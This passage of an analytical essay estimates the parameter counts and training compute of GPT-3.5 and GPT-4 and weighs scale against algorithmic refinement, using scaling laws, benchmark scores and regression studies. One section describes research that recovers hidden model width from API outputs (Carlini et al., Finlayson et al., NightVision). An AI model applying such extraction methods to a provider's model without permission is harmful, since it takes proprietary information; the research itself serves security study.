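In October 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gave a different number. It compared the researchers' own small program-writing model with ten or so existing systems and listed each one's parameter count, including 175 billion for text-davinci-003 and only 20 billion for gpt-3.5-turbo. Many readers took the second figure for an accidental disclosure of inside knowledge. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article without citing it and had no direct knowledge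 of ChatGPT's size.

After the withdrawal, the 20 billion figure has no more authority than the magazine article. The withdrawal should also lower confidence in the 175 billion figure in the same table, since Singh and colleagues gave no evidence for that either. Their test results don't help decide between the two numbers, because model size has little visible effect on scores in tests like these. On the Python tasks, text-davinci-003 scored 82.5 and gpt-3.5-turbo 80.6, but a 770-million-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the tasks scored 80.5.

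### What a model's outputs reveal about its width

For gpt-3.5-turbo, there is better evidence than hearsay. As a language model processes a token, it passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and the length of that list is the model's width. At the end, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 scores for GPT-4. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, with weights that are fixed after training.

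If the width were two, all 100,000 scores would depend on the same two numbers, and every complete set of scores the model could produce would be a blend of two basic sets. However many sets one looked at, they would vary in only two independent ways. With a width of 4,096, they would vary in 4,096 independent ways, still far fewer than 100,000. Outsiders can therefore detect the width from the outputs if they can see enough of the scores.

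Two research groups found this out at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the widths of five OpenAI models, not including GPT-4, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers published the widths of three older, smaller models: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the other two, which were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

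Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 from the version OpenAI labelled 0125, and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions in them. They took this as an upper limit on the width, because faulty outputs can add spurious directions but cannot remove real ones. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 (2¹²), because developers traditionally choose powers of two.

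The last step is open to doubt because OpenAI does not always choose powers of two. The confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Both are multiples of 512. So is 4,608, which falls inside the measured range and would fit without assuming that any outputs were faulty. For a given number of layers, a width of 4,608 would give the model only about 27% more parameters than a width of 4,096.

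To get from width to parameters, one also needs the depth. In an ordinary network of the GPT type, the number of parameters is roughly

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters, very near its published size. A network with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, a common combination, would have 6.4 billion parameters. This is why Finlayson and colleagues thought that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters. Other depths are possible, but developers avoid networks that are very narrow or very wide for their size because they tend to perform worse. An ordinary network with a width of 4,096 would need about 99 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 has at three times the width, and about 870 layers to reach 175 billion.

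The width therefore makes it almost certain that this version of gpt-3.5-turbo was not an ordinary network of 175 billion parameters, but its total could still be large if it was a mixture of experts. Adding experts to such a model doesn't change its width, so one with 7 billion active parameters could have 20 billion in total, or many more. Finlayson and colleagues point this out and add that OpenAI may have changed the model's size and architecture since its launch.

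The result also does not apply to the larger models in the series, so code-davinci-002 and the two text-davinci models could still have had 175 billion parameters. But it does show that figures from different models in the series should not be mixed. To use 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a network with 7 billion active parameters would have had to train on 62 trillion tokens, almost five times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The compute estimate and the measured width therefore almost certainly describe different networks.

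OpenAI and other companies have since restricted the features that made these measurements possible. In July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues presented NightVision in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. This method needs less information, using the probability of each token the model produces and its response time to estimate depth and parameter count as well as width. They tested it on 32 open-source models whose sizes are public, so those tests provide no estimates for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

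Its average error was 23% for width and, provided the width was right, about 53% for depth and parameter count in models with at least 3 billion parameters. An error of that size would be small enough to tell a model with 7 billion parameters from one with 175 billion, but too large to decide between Semafor's estimate of one trillion parameters and SemiAnalysis's 1.8 trillion. Ellis and colleagues also report needing more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would have cost about $12 million at GPT-4's last listed output price. By the time they published, OpenAI had shut down the original GPT-4.

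### How much bigger was GPT-4?

The table below compares the two models, subject to these reservations. The GPT-3.5 column assumes an ordinary network with 175 billion parameters, which is a guess about the base model, not gpt-3.5-turbo. Dividing the training compute by six times the parameter count gives about 2.5 trillion tokens (2.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹)). The GPT-4 column uses the SemiAnalysis figures and Epoch AI's compute estimate.

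| Quantity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| Tokens | 2.5 trillion | 13 trillion | 5 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 |

The total number of parameters grew tenfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the number of active parameters, the only ones that count toward training compute, grew by 60%. On a log scale, this 60% increase accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in training compute, and longer training accounts for the rest.

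The tenfold figure is the product of a 1.6-fold rise in active parameters and a factor of 6.4 from the switch to a mixture of experts. The second factor is the ratio of GPT-4's total parameters to its active ones. Any benefit from the added experts counts as an algorithmic refinement, since they add little compute. The 1.8 trillion parameter total is therefore mostly evidence for algorithmic refinement, though some people cite it as proof that scale produced GPT-4.

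OpenAI's prices are weak evidence that active parameters grew only modestly, since the cost of running a model depends partly on how many it has. GPT-4 cost 1.5 times as much as text-davinci-003 for input and 3 times as much for output. If compute per token had grown tenfold, OpenAI would have had trouble offering those prices unless it had become far more efficient or accepted a much thinner margin.

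All of this depends on the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts and on the details of the mixture. The next table keeps both models' compute fixed and changes only the account of GPT-4's architecture. It assumes that Hotz's version uses two of its eight experts at a time and that Semafor's is an ordinary network that uses all its parameters on every token, though neither source specified this.

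| Account of GPT-4 | Active parameters | Tokens implied | Growth in active parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 280 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.6 times | 5.0 times |
| Hotz, two experts of eight | 440 billion | 8.0 trillion | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Semafor, ordinary network | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 5.7 times | 1.4 times |

If the last row is correct, the conclusion about model size is reversed. Most of the extra compute would have gone into a bigger network, and the narrow version of the scale account, which credits the increase in parameters alone, would be fairly plausible. The evidence favours the first row, because two of the leaks and Nvidia's label describe a mixture of experts. But the compute ratio is 8 in every row, which is a reason to trust statements about compute more than statements about size.

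The amount of unique text may have grown less than the total number of tokens because, according to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on its text twice. If text made up most of the 13 trillion tokens, the number of unique tokens was closer to 6.5 trillion. That is 2.6 times GPT-3.5's 2.5 trillion, if GPT-3.5 was trained on everything only once. Training on repeated text takes as much compute as training on new text, but the model presumably learns less from it.

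OpenAI's remark about its "theoretical foundations" leaves open the possibility that GPT-4 gained from a better balance between parameters and tokens. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the optimum under the Chinchilla law is about 20. On the figures above, GPT-3.5 was already at 14, so most of the correction would have come between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with little left for GPT-4 to gain. GPT-4 trained on 46 tokens per active parameter by these estimates, but the Chinchilla law describes ordinary networks, and it is unclear how to judge that ratio in a mixture of experts. The inference that GPT-4 had little to gain depends on the two uncertain numbers behind GPT-3.5's token count. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on no more text than GPT-3, its compute would have been 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4's would have been 67 times as large instead of 8.

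If GPT-3.5's training compute was exactly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 90% interval for GPT-4 puts the ratio of GPT-4's compute to GPT-3.5's between about 3 and 17. If the GPT-3.5 figure is instead accurate to within a factor of three, the standard Epoch AI sets for its most reliable entries, and the two errors are independent, the range widens to roughly 2 to 30. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Epoch AI rates the GPT-3.5 entry as much less reliable than that.

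On a log scale, refinements contributed as much as compute only if they multiplied the efficiency of training by the same factor as compute grew. With the central estimates, OpenAI's training would have had to become about eight times as efficient between the two models. The required factor is three if GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of its interval and seventeen if it was at the top.

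## Test results and scaling predictions in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret but published many of its scores. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on seven academic benchmarks and 34 exams and programming contests, and describes how OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from far smaller models. The scores show how large the gain was, and the predictions bear on whether more compute could have produced such a gain without any change to the model's design or training method.

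### The size of the gap

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Missed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 55% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 85.5 | 95.3 | 68% |
| ARC | Grade-school science questions | 85.2 | 96.3 | 75% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6 | 87.5 | 32% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 48.1 | 67.0 | 36% |
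| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 47% |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 57.1 | 92.0 | 81% |

All scores are out of 100. The last column shows GPT-4's gain as a share of the points GPT-3.5 missed, because a model at 85 has less room to improve than one at 48.

The GSM-8K gain is the largest and the least trustworthy. GPT-4's pre-training data included training questions from GSM-8K and a second mathematics benchmark, MATH. These made up a tiny fraction of the data, but OpenAI advises readers to treat the GSM-8K score as something between an ordinary test result and the result of tuning a model for the test. OpenAI also lists "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include worked solutions, for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, so the prompts may have differed too.

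Leaked test questions seem to matter less. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for pieces of the benchmark questions and found about a quarter of HumanEval there. On the remaining problems, GPT-4 scored 65.6, compared with 67.0 on the full set.

The exam results are more uneven. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 exams, the same on seven and lower on one, the AMC 10, a mathematics competition. On three of the seven ties, GPT-3.5 already had the top mark, so GPT-4 could not improve. Three other ties were on tests of writing or literature. Both models got 4 out of 6 for writing on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and 2 out of 5 on each of the Advanced Placement (AP) English exams, which American pupils take for college credit. But on AP Calculus, the mark rose from 1 to 4. OpenAI's changes between the two models did little for essays, at least as graded on these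 exams.

Some of GPT-4's gain on exams came from its ability to read images. GPT-3.5 could read only text, so it had to answer questions about graphs and diagrams without seeing them. On the quantitative part of the GRE, GPT-3.5 scored 147, GPT-4 without images 157 and GPT-4 with images 163. Without images, GPT-4 scored the same as GPT-3.5 on AP Microeconomics and AP US History. The part of the gain that came from images is weak evidence of how well either model handles text.

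The best-known result is the bar exam, which qualifies American lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI placed at about the 10th and 90th percentiles of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the 90th percentile in OpenAI's documents. The figure resembles one from a February sitting in Illinois, and most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. He put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers, compared with the 2nd for GPT-3.5. Among those who passed, he put GPT-4 at the 45th percentile in his tables and the 48th in his abstract.

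The correction makes GPT-4's exam result less impressive, but it affects the comparison between the models much less. Against first-time candidates, GPT-4 still ranks 60 percentile points above GPT-3.5, compared with 80 in OpenAI's figures, and the 85-point rise in the score itself does not depend on percentiles. However, half of that score comes from essays, and Martínez also doubted the essay marks. The graders were lawyers who had no official marking scheme and did not report any training in marking this exam.

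He did reproduce the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7% in the original test. When he varied the prompt, GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples. Prompting alone moved the score by 8.6 points, about half the MMLU gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparisons that gave the two models different prompts, including the one on GSM-8K, therefore deserve some suspicion.

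### Before or after post-training

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of the exams to both the GPT-4 base model and the model after RLHF. According to an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The RLHF model scored higher on 13 of the 28 tests and lower on 15. A large percentage difference can amount to only a few questions, as on AP Microeconomics, where the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, or by four questions out of 30.

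The benchmark table supports the same conclusion. OpenAI used the base version of GPT-4 for all seven benchmarks, so GPT-4's own post-training contributed nothing to its 16-point lead over GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

TruthfulQA gave a different result. It tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of that improvement may have come from training on them. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched how often the answer was right, but post-training made the match much poorer.

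These results make it very unlikely that better post-training produced the gain on multiple-choice exams. They are weaker evidence about other tasks. OpenAI did not compare the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on free-response questions, because its way of posing them favours a model that can follow instructions. The multiple-choice prompts included solved examples, which make up for much of a base model's weakness at following instructions. Users seldom write such prompts, so post-training may have helped them more than it helped exam scores. In a blind comparison of replies to 5,214 user prompts, people preferred the finished GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts.

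For the exams, OpenAI tested a post-trained GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT, and published no scores for its base model. If post-training lowered GPT-3.5's scores, part of GPT-4's lead would come from avoiding that loss. The small average effect of RLHF on GPT-4 makes a large loss unlikely, but nobody has published the test that would rule it out.

Placing the gain in pre-training does not divide it between scale and refinement, because both take effect at that stage.

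### What OpenAI predicted in advance

A company can afford only one training run of GPT-4's size, so it cannot try out many settings at full scale. OpenAI therefore developed methods that behave the same way in small runs as in large ones, and used the small runs to forecast the large one. It fitted this scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to its small training runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each small run used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest small run used at most about 2 × 10²¹, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

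OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, using no partial results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the predicted value.

Loss on computer code means little to most people, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For a set of problems it used the formula

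−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose a small model solves typical problems 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the left-hand side is 3. If k is 0.1, a thousand times the compute multiplies that by 1000⁻⁰·¹, or 0.5, which gives 1.5 and a typical pass rate of 22%. A smooth decline on the logarithmic scale has become a fourfold rise in the rate of success.

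OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method extrapolates from small models' pass rates, so it needs problems that those models sometimes solve and could not have forecast an ability they lacked entirely.

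Performance on some tasks did not change smoothly with scale. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking when the bet's outcome points to the wrong answer. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

The accurate predictions are good evidence for part of the scale account. OpenAI trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4, and they differed from it mainly in compute. So with those methods, adding compute kept lowering the loss over a ten-thousandfold range, without levelling off unexpectedly. There is no sign that GPT-4's low loss came from an improvement that appeared only in the final run.

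But the same feature means the predictions cannot show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from refinement. The curve cannot show whether GPT-4's recipe is better than GPT-3.5's, because no run on it used the GPT-3.5 recipe. A team with a recipe half as efficient could have fitted a curve of the same shape and predicted the performance of its own, weaker model just as accurately.

OpenAI's graph of the loss shows only GPT-4 and the small models. Adding GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI surely had the numbers, would have let outsiders estimate how much refinements contributed. Suppose GPT-3.5's loss had matched that of a model built with GPT-4's recipe and one sixteenth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-3.5 had actually used one eighth, the newer recipe would have needed only half the compute for the same result, and refinements would have contributed a factor of two. The comparison would be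 rough, since a model that had seen more code would do better on this test whatever its general quality.

A supporter of the refinement account can also argue that GPT-4's loss was predictable partly because of refinements. If OpenAI had used training settings that worked in small runs but failed in large ones, GPT-4 would have ended with a higher loss than its compute allowed. Small runs also take little compute, which makes them a natural place to find and test the "small wins" that Altman described. Both points are plausible, but OpenAI did not say how much its new methods reduced the loss.

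### The estimated sizes in the Chinchilla law

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's curve, but they can put the estimated sizes of the two models into a published one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. From the results they derived the Chinchilla law:

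L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the loss that even an ideal model would have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss, which a larger training run can shrink.

For GPT-3.5, with 175 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, the reducible loss is

406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(2.5 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.0611 + 0.1387 = 0.1998.

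For GPT-4, with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, it is

406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.3 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.0521 + 0.0874 = 0.1395.

The larger scale cuts the reducible loss from about 0.20 to about 0.14, a fall of 30%. About 85% of the fall comes from the extra tokens and 15% from the extra parameters. If these sizes are anywhere near correct, the narrow version of the scale account, which credits model size alone, explains only a small part of the fall.

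The coefficients contain an error, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a graph in the Chinchilla paper, using the position and colour of each dot, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. One cause was rounding. The exponent on D was really 0.2849, and writing it as 0.28 inflates the token term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead researchers on the original paper later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to the recovered data:

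L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these coefficients, the reducible loss is 0.120 for GPT-3.5 and 0.084 for GPT-4. Both figures are much lower than before because the irreducible loss, which comes from the text itself, is higher in the new fit. The reducible loss still falls by 30%, and about three quarters of that fall comes from training on more tokens. Correcting the rounding without refitting gives 0.183 and 0.129, also a 30% fall.

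*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens holds under various changes to the analysis. That stability is reassuring, but it concerns only this one set of experiments. Scaling laws in general are more fragile. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on them, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

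The sizes of the two models add more uncertainty than the coefficients do. The next table uses the corrected law and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reducible loss, GPT-3.5 | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sizes, as above | 0.120 | 0.084 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 trained on only 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 56% |
| GPT-4 learned nothing from its second pass over the text | 0.120 | 0.093 | 22% |
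| GPT-4 was an ordinary network with 1 trillion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens | 0.120 | 0.086 | 28% |
| All 1.8 trillion parameters counted as if active | 0.120 | 0.060 | 50% |

Changing GPT-3.5's token count affects the result most, and that count is also one of the least certain numbers. The row for the second pass matters because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that did not repeat text, and the true figure probably lies between 22% and 30%. Under the corrected law, splitting GPT-4's compute differently between parameters and tokens barely changes the result, so this part of the calculation does not depend much on which leak is right.

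The last row gives a rough upper limit on what the mixture of experts could have added. Counting only active parameters ignores any benefit from the extra experts, while counting all parameters treats a mixture as equal to an ordinary network of the same total size, which surely overstates the benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage of such architectures shrinks in very large models.

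Every row also relies on a long extrapolation. GPT-4's estimated 280 billion active parameters are more than 17 times as many as in the largest model used to fit the law, and its 13 trillion training tokens are 26 times as many as in the longest of those training runs.

The calculation is a crude version of the imagined experiment that runs the old recipe with GPT-4's compute, except that it uses DeepMind's recipe instead of GPT-3.5's. It does not measure the effect of OpenAI's refinements. If they had made training eight times as efficient, matching the growth in compute, the law would predict a further fall of about 31%, from 0.084 to about 0.058. Comparing the real losses with the calculated ones could reveal that extra fall, but OpenAI has not published the losses of both models on any common text.

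### Why loss does not convert into test scores

Most of the loss is irreducible, so a 30% fall in the reducible part lowers the total only from 1.89 to 1.83 with the original coefficients, and from 1.94 to 1.90 with the corrected ones. On average, GPT-4 would give the correct next token a probability only 4% to 6% higher than GPT-3.5 did (for example, 0.52 or 0.53 instead of 0.50). Yet GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors on MMLU. The small change in loss does not show that scale explains only a small part of that improvement, for several reasons.

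Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with passing exams. Much text consists of word endings, set phrases and names that have already appeared, which a weaker model also predicts well. Suppose the whole improvement of 0.06 came from the one token in fifty that depends on knowledge or reasoning. The loss on those tokens would fall by 3, and the probability of the correct token would rise about 20-fold. Nobody knows how the real improvement is spread across tokens, but it need not be even.

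Many tests also require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step solution without error 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large gain in the score. But a model that already gets nearly everything right cannot raise its score much, however far its loss falls.

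Finally, models with the same loss can have learned different things. The Chinchilla law predicts nearly equal losses for GPT-3 (2.002) and Gopher (1.993), an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. The law accounts only for parameters and tokens, and omits all other differences between the two models, including the choice of training text. Adding textbooks to the training data, for example, might raise exam scores substantially while barely changing the average loss on web pages.

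### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

Although the link between loss and test scores is weak, one forecaster used it to predict GPT-4's MMLU score, publishing the prediction in early 2023, before the model's release. The forecaster assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, which gave a loss of 1.873 under the original Chinchilla formula. To convert this loss into a score, the forecaster fitted a straight line to the calculated losses and known MMLU scores of five existing models, from the small GPT-J at 27.3% to Google's PaLM at 69.3%. This gave a predicted score of 78.9% for GPT-4.

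The predicted score would have beaten every published result at the time, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7.5 points higher than predicted. The forecaster had allowed for almost no algorithmic improvements and later commented that the predictions were therefore probably somewhat conservative. Refinements might explain the difference, but a missed forecast is not enough to establish that.

However, the forecast also assumed too small a training run. At six operations per parameter per token, training 175 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the current estimate for GPT-4. With the leaked parameter and token counts, the same formula and line give 88%, slightly above the real score. A larger run would account for the whole error, so the error is not evidence of algorithmic refinements.

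For GPT-3.5, the line predicts an MMLU score of 75% based on an estimated 2.5 trillion training tokens, but the model scored 70.0%. By this estimate, the increase in scale accounts for 12 of the 16 points between the two models. The remaining four might reflect algorithmic refinements. They might equally mean that GPT-3.5 trained on less text than estimated, since the line predicts 70% for 1.3 trillion tokens.

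The estimate of three quarters should carry little weight. The five models behind the line came from different teams with different recipes, so some of the gain it associates with lower loss came from better recipes. Two of the five, GPT-3 and Gopher, differ by 16 points at almost the same calculated loss, as much as the entire gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimate also depends on the choice of a straight line. One reader of the forecast fitted another curve that reaches 100% at a loss of 1.8304, just above the 1.8295 calculated for GPT-4 from the leaked sizes.

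OpenAI's own forecasts were more accurate because the company could train small models with GPT-4's recipe and extrapolate from their results, while outsiders had to combine results from models that differed in recipe as well as scale.

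## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

OpenAI changed the recipe and the training compute together, so comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does not show how much each contributed. Several research groups have instead compared many models from many developers to estimate how fast recipes improved across the field, and one can apply that rate to OpenAI. On the main published rates, algorithmic refinements produced between a sixth and a half of the gain, measured on a log scale, and compute produced the rest. The rates are so uncertain that the true share could lie well outside that range.

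### How a regression separates the two causes

The basic method compares models that perform equally well but came out at different dates. Suppose a 2020 model reached a given loss with 100 units of compute, and a 2022 model reached the same loss with 25. Training recipes would then have become four times as efficient in two years, or twice as efficient each year.

Such pairs are rare, and the share of a gain credited to algorithms depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives an example from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Algorithmic refinements would have looked less important if the target had been easier, because the early models could have reached it with a little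 more compute. Refinements would have explained almost the whole gain if the target had been so hard that the early models might not have reached it with any amount of compute.

Researchers can avoid choosing a target by fitting a regression to all the models that predicts performance from compute and date. The coefficient on compute describes how performance varies with compute among models of the same date, and the coefficient on date describes how it varies with date among models trained with the same compute. Dividing the second coefficient by the first shows how much extra compute a year of algorithmic improvement is worth. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

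The data must also include some large old models and some small new ones. If every new model had used more compute than the last, a regression could not separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Newer models do tend to use more compute, so the estimates depend heavily on the exceptions.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 usable models published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a recorded loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, because near-identical models would have made the results look more certain than they were.

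They started from the Chinchilla form of the scaling law and replaced N and D with effective values that grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the date of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. If n were 0.5, a network with 1 billion parameters published a year after Y₀ would count as one with 1.65 billion. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. They judged each version by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the results they had held out. The version they chose accounted for about 91% of the variation in those results.

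Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years. The estimated doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year. Sevilla, whose threefold yearly rate appeared earlier, is one of the paper's authors, so the two figures amount to a single estimate.

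Ho and colleagues then compared the contributions of algorithms and compute in two ways. The simpler way was to extend the rate of algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023. This gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. They warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, since nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

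The other way uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit when each factor's share depends on the order of counting. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the earlier example of 8 times the compute and a recipe twice as efficient, compute contributes 7 of the 15 extra units if counted first and 14 if counted last. Its Shapley value is therefore 10.5 units, or 70% of the gain, compared with 75% on the log scale.

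Ho and colleagues applied this method to the predicted fall in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They concluded that compute had produced 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms 5–40%. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, both with pre-transformer designs, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

These percentages do not apply directly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study attributed 7% of the gain in the step to GPT-3 to algorithms, largely because compute grew so much in those years. The later step probably involved only about eight times as much compute, over a year or less. It is fairer to apply the study's rate of algorithmic improvement to the actual interval.

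### An informal count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar calculation without a regression in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps from a trained model, for example by giving it tools. An abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), gives his rates as about half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and algorithms.

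According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put GPT-2's training compute at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, an increase of 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Four years of algorithmic progress at his rate of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year would add 2 more. Algorithms would then account for 33–38% of the combined growth in orders of magnitude, excluding unhobbling. His rate is close to that of Ho and colleagues, but he based it on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, so it adds little evidence about language models.

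### Estimates from benchmark scores

The 2024 study measured only loss, and only the effects of pre-training. More recent studies use test scores, which capture some post-training as well.

Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because new models soon reach full marks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model scores about 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability rises above the difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, has 2.65.

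They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The constant k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from families of models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's language model LLaMA, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

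The estimate depends entirely on those twelve LLaMA models. The first two families give factors of 5 and 4 per year, but the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Allowing for statistical error, they put the range at 1 to 50 per year.

The estimate of six times a year may also be too high for 2022. In the same study, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after that. The average over the whole period was 0.55 a year, of which 0.297 came from better recipes and about 0.25 from compute. If compute also contributed 0.25 a year before April 2024, recipes contributed only 0.10, which corresponds to 1.8 times a year. This correction is rough, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both date from the slower period.

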